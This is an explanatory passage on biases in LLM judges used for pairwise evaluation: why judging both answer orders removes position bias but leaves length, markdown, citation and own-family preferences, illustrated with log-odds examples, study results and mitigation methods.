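1. Swapping a pair changes each answer's slot but not its text.
2. An answer's length, formatting and style are part of its text, so they move with it.
3. A judge that prefers one of these features therefore favours the same answer in both orders, just as it would if that answer were better.
4. Averaging over both orders cancels only the preferences that stay with a slot.

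Averaging therefore keeps a content-based bias along with the judge's preference for quality, because both belong to the answer-dependent part of the earlier split rather than the order-dependent part.

Let q be the judge's preference for x because of its quality, c its preference for x because of its length or style, and s the slot bonus, all in log-odds. The log-odds for x are q + c + s in the first slot and q + c − s in the second, so their average is q + c. Further calls to the same judge can't show how much of this sum is bias.

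Suppose answers x and y are equally good, but x is longer and the judge gives it a length bonus of 0.4. The judge also gives a bonus of 1 to whichever answer comes first.

| | Log-odds for x | Probability that x wins |
|---|---|---|
| x in first slot | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 80.2% |
| x in second slot | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 35.4% |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.32 | 57.8% |

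Averaging the log-odds removes the slot bonus but leaves the length bonus, which would still be 0.4 after a thousand swaps. Averaging the probabilities instead makes x's lead slightly smaller, as it does with any preference.

More data can make the problem worse. If one system always writes the longer answer, its expected win rate in a counterbalanced test with this judge is 57.8%. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so an evaluator might attribute the lead to chance. With 10,000 questions, it is about 0.5 points, and the wordier system looks clearly better. A Bradley–Terry model with a slot bonus has the same problem, because its estimate of the system's strength would include the length bonus.

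Position bias is easier to correct than length bias because an evaluator can put either answer first. Making the shorter answer as long as the longer one means rewriting it, which may also change its quality.

### How ties can hide a content bias

In the threshold model, the swap-and-tie rule returns a tie whenever the judge's overall preference is smaller than the slot bonus, whatever the reason for that preference. If the slot bonus is 0.5 points, the rule returns a tie when two answers are equally good but one gets a length bonus of 0.4, and also when they are the same length but one is better by 0.4.

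Let q be x's real advantage in points, and suppose x is the longer answer in every pair. The table shows when each answer wins under the rule.

| Slot bonus | x wins if | Tie if | y wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | q > 0.1 | q is between −0.9 and 0.1 | q < −0.9 |
| 0.1 | q > −0.3 | q is between −0.5 and −0.3 | q < −0.5 |

With the larger slot bonus, x needs to be only 0.1 points better to win, while y needs to be 0.9 points better. The length bonus shifts the range of ties but doesn't change its width. If q is spread evenly from −2 to 2 and each tie counts as half a win, x's win rate is 60% in both rows, the same as it would be with no slot bonus. The rule can therefore hide the length bias on individual pairs and still leave it in the overall win rate.

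On a test set of only equally good answers, the judge with the larger slot bonus would call every pair a tie and appear to have no length bias. The judge with the smaller bonus would choose the longer answer every time, although both have the same length bias. Less position bias can therefore make a judge's content bias easier to see, and an evaluator who compares the two shouldn't conclude that the judge with the smaller bonus is more biased.

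### Formatting and citations

Soumik tested the effect of formatting with 50 pairs in which one answer used markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no net preference.

After averaging over both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a markdown preference score of 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40. Only GPT-4o was close to neutral, at 0.10. The swap-and-tie rule changed these scores by at most 0.06.

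Some of this preference may be justified. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time, and headings and lists may well make a calculation easier to follow. On creative writing, their scores were only 0.25 and 0. Soumik and a volunteer checked the preference by judging 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges that strongly preferred it. The gap suggests a real bias, but its size is uncertain because there were only two annotators and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

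Displayed citations can have an even larger effect. In each of Zhao and colleagues' general-knowledge pairs, the two answers are identical except that one has citations. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of comparisons and called a tie in the other 14.2%.

The swap-and-tie rule counts a pair as a tie if either order gives a tie, so ties in 14.2% of comparisons could affect at most 28.4% of pairs. The cited answer would still win in both orders on at least 71.6% of pairs.

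The rule's effect is much less certain for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the cited answer 50.9% of the time and called a tie 48.8% of the time. If its ties fell on the same pairs in both orders, the cited answer would win about half of all pairs under the rule. If nearly every pair had a win in one order and a tie in the other, the cited answer would win about 2%. Averaging, with half a point for each tie, gives the cited answer a 75.3% win rate in both cases.

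A preference like this can change a ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared four systems on 200 questions, again in both orders. Two systems gave full answers, one with citations displayed and one without. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the version with citations had a win rate of 98.2%, and the version without them had 66.6%. In direct comparisons between the two, the version with citations won 371 of 400 and tied the rest.

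### Why two studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But Soumik found clear preferences for longer answers in three of the same judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), whose correlations in Norman and colleagues' study were 0.0025 or less.

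The studies measured different things. MT-Bench answers come from different chatbots, so the longer answer in a pair may also be more accurate, less relevant or better organised. A correlation combines all these effects, so a judge's preference for length could go unnoticed if the longer answers were often worse in other ways. Soumik instead had a model expand short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie.

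The correlation itself may also be flawed. Suppose x is 100 words longer than y and the judge prefers x in both orders. The verdict is "first" when x comes first and "second" when it comes second. If the calculation uses the first answer's length minus the second's, the difference changes from +100 to −100 along with the verdict, and both comparisons show a preference for length. If it always uses x's length minus y's, the difference stays at +100 while the verdict reverses, so the two comparisons cancel out. Every consistent judge would then have a correlation near zero, however strongly it preferred long answers.

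Norman and colleagues don't explain which calculation they used, but their figures are suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs in two orders, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.014 in either direction, while the median of the 21 published values is 0.003. This makes the result only weak evidence that length bias has disappeared, though it doesn't prove there is a problem with the calculation, because all the judges saw the same pairs and their chance errors would be similar.

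Soumik's measurements have a weakness too, because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. Positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer, so a judge that always picked the first slot would score +0.36 even if length had no effect on its choices. The last column of the table is the most useful because it comes from judging both orders under the swap-and-tie rule.

| Judge | One call, minimal prompt | One call with reasoning | Both orders, with reasoning and criteria |
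|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The preference for length survived judging both orders. Between the last two columns, no score changed by more than 0.10, which is within the standard error of up to 0.14 for a score from 50 pairs. For GPT-4o, asking for reasoning made much more difference than adding the second order did. (One of Soumik's summary claims is that all five judges prefer concise answers, but the table contradicts it.)

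Extra words don't always help an answer. Zhao and colleagues added filler to one answer in each pair, and their three judges chose the shorter answer in 92% to 100% of comparisons. These judges were newer than Soumik's, but the kind of text probably matters too. Soumik's expansions contained elaboration that could pass for useful detail, while Zhao and colleagues' filler may have been easy to recognise.

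Length can also be a sign of quality. When Soumik cut full answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. An evaluator who knows only that a judge tends to choose longer answers can't tell whether it is rewarding completeness or filler.

### Preference for a model's own family

A judge may favour answers written by itself or a related model. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measures this self-preference by judging each pair in both orders, recording a tie when the winner changes with the order, and counting how often the judge prefers its own answer. Swapping keeps position from distorting the count, but the count could still be high because the judge writes better answers than its rivals.

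In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. They used four families of open models, all now old: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference in the strict sense.

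| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate with its own family's judge | Win rate with the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The Llama difference reflects rounding.) All four families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 points on average. It is simpler to compare each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but the result is misleading. That measure gives the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge almost none, mainly because every judge tended to prefer Qwen's answers to Yi's.

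Awuni and colleagues also had people compare some of the answers. On the pairs where two annotators agreed, accounting for their preference barely changed the estimated family effect, so quality differences that people noticed don't seem to explain the effect.

Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, but familiarity would explain why swapping can't remove it, since an answer's wording is the same in either slot.

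These judges also had very large order effects, which probably hid some of the family preference. Swapping the answers reversed the winner on 55.4% of pairs overall and on 78.8% with the Gemma judge. Averaging gives each answer in a reversed pair half a point. If the Gemma judge reversed its choice equally often on pairs that included a Gemma answer, its 54.3% support for its own family implies that it chose the Gemma answer on about 70% of those pairs that it judged consistently.

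Newer judges still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

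The researchers randomised the order instead of judging every list both ways, then estimated how much each position affected the rankings. Subtracting these position effects left the average effect unchanged at 1.22 places, as expected from the argument above. Hiding the authors' names didn't prevent the effect. On a subset of 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown.

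This result shows that the judges disagree systematically, but not that each one is wrong about its own answers. A model that favors thorough answers will probably write them and also rank them highly. Independent ratings by physicians could help separate bias from a defensible standard of quality, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting them.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes another check, which compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer from another model. If the two rates are equal, the judge may simply be bad at recognising weak answers to hard questions, so only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second counts as self-preference.

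### When order and content interact

The argument's third premise requires a content bias to be equally strong in both slots. Suppose instead that a judge gives displayed citations a bonus of 0.8 in log-odds, but only in the first answer. The judge has no other slot bonus, and x and y are equally good.

| Which answers have citations | Log-odds for x, x first | Log-odds for x, x second | Average |
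|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

A test would show no position bias if both answers were plain, but a strong one if both had citations. When only x has citations, averaging gives x an advantage of 0.4. This removes the effect of order but leaves half of the citation bonus.

Subtracting a fixed slot bonus works badly here. If the evaluator estimated the bonus from the plain pairs, it would be zero and the subtraction would change nothing. Estimated from pairs where both answers had citations, it would be 0.8. Subtracting that from the middle row would change x's log-odds from 0.8 and 0 to 0 and 0.8, which moves the bias to the other order. Judging both orders is safer when order and content interact, although it still doesn't remove the content bias.

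The order effects that Zhao and colleagues found on pairs with citations may be a real example, although a constant slot bonus combined with a tendency to call ties could also explain them. Testing the judge on two answers with citations, and on two plain answers with different wording but similar quality, would help tell these explanations apart. A bonus like the one in the table would affect only the pair with citations, whereas a constant slot bonus should affect both pairs.

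### Methods that act on content

An evaluator can reduce length bias by adding a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model and then predicting which system would win if the answers were equally long. In the first example, this would subtract the length bonus of 0.4 and leave the two systems tied.

The method can also remove credit for real quality. In Ansari and colleagues' study, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after accounting for the question, judge, author and position. Some of that difference may be a bias towards length and some may be a fair reward for more complete answers, but the verdicts alone don't show how much each contributes.

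Correcting for length doesn't remove other content biases. Awuni and colleagues found that the family effect was just as strong after they controlled for length. They also compared it with the gaps on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that adjusts its win rates for length. The family effect averaged 6.7 points, which was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten. The median gap was 1.09 points. This is only a comparison of sizes, because the leaderboard used a different judge and different systems.

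Zhao and colleagues tried both warning the judge about citations and removing them before it compared the answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer when both answers were correct but the cited one left out a necessary step.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Mild warning about citations | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
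| Strictest instructions | 2% | 11% | 15% |
| Removing citations first | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The strictest instructions told the judge to call a tie if both final answers were correct and differed only in presentation or in the detail of their reasoning. This removed the bias but also made the judge ignore a real difference in quality. The mild warning worked much better. On a separate set of pairs in which the cited answer was slightly less specific, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 50.5% of the time without a warning. With the mild warning, all three judges stopped choosing it. Warnings about order were far less effective in the 2023 studies, perhaps because a judge can recognise and discount a displayed citation more easily than the effect of reading order.

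Removing the citations took two model calls per comparison. The first converted both answers into records with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning and any missing support, and the second compared the records. When the original answers differed only in their citations, all three judges returned a tie every time. However, the method cost more than five times as much as a single call, and the first call may do some of the judging by recording what support is missing.

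Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, which should work similarly for markdown. That study didn't test the idea, but asking for reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4.

Giving the judge a reference answer works differently, by making errors easier to see. If one answer is wrong, the judge's preference for the correct one may outweigh its preference for length or style. A reference is less useful when both answers are correct, as in most of the tests above, because a bias toward length or style can still decide the verdict.

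Family preference is easiest to avoid at the design stage. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares ways of giving a model retrieved documents, uses GPT-5.1 to write both answers in every pair and to judge them, so a preference for that model's style shouldn't favour either answer. It also swaps the order of each pair to address position bias, and checks some of its scores against Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which agreed moderately well with GPT-5.1's.

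When the answers come from different model families, an evaluator can use judges unrelated to either one, or a panel that gives every family equal weight. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a balanced panel changed 18.5% of pairwise results. But a mixed panel can't cancel a bias that its members share. Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all strongly preferred markdown in Soumik's tests, so combining their verdicts would still favour the system that used more of it.
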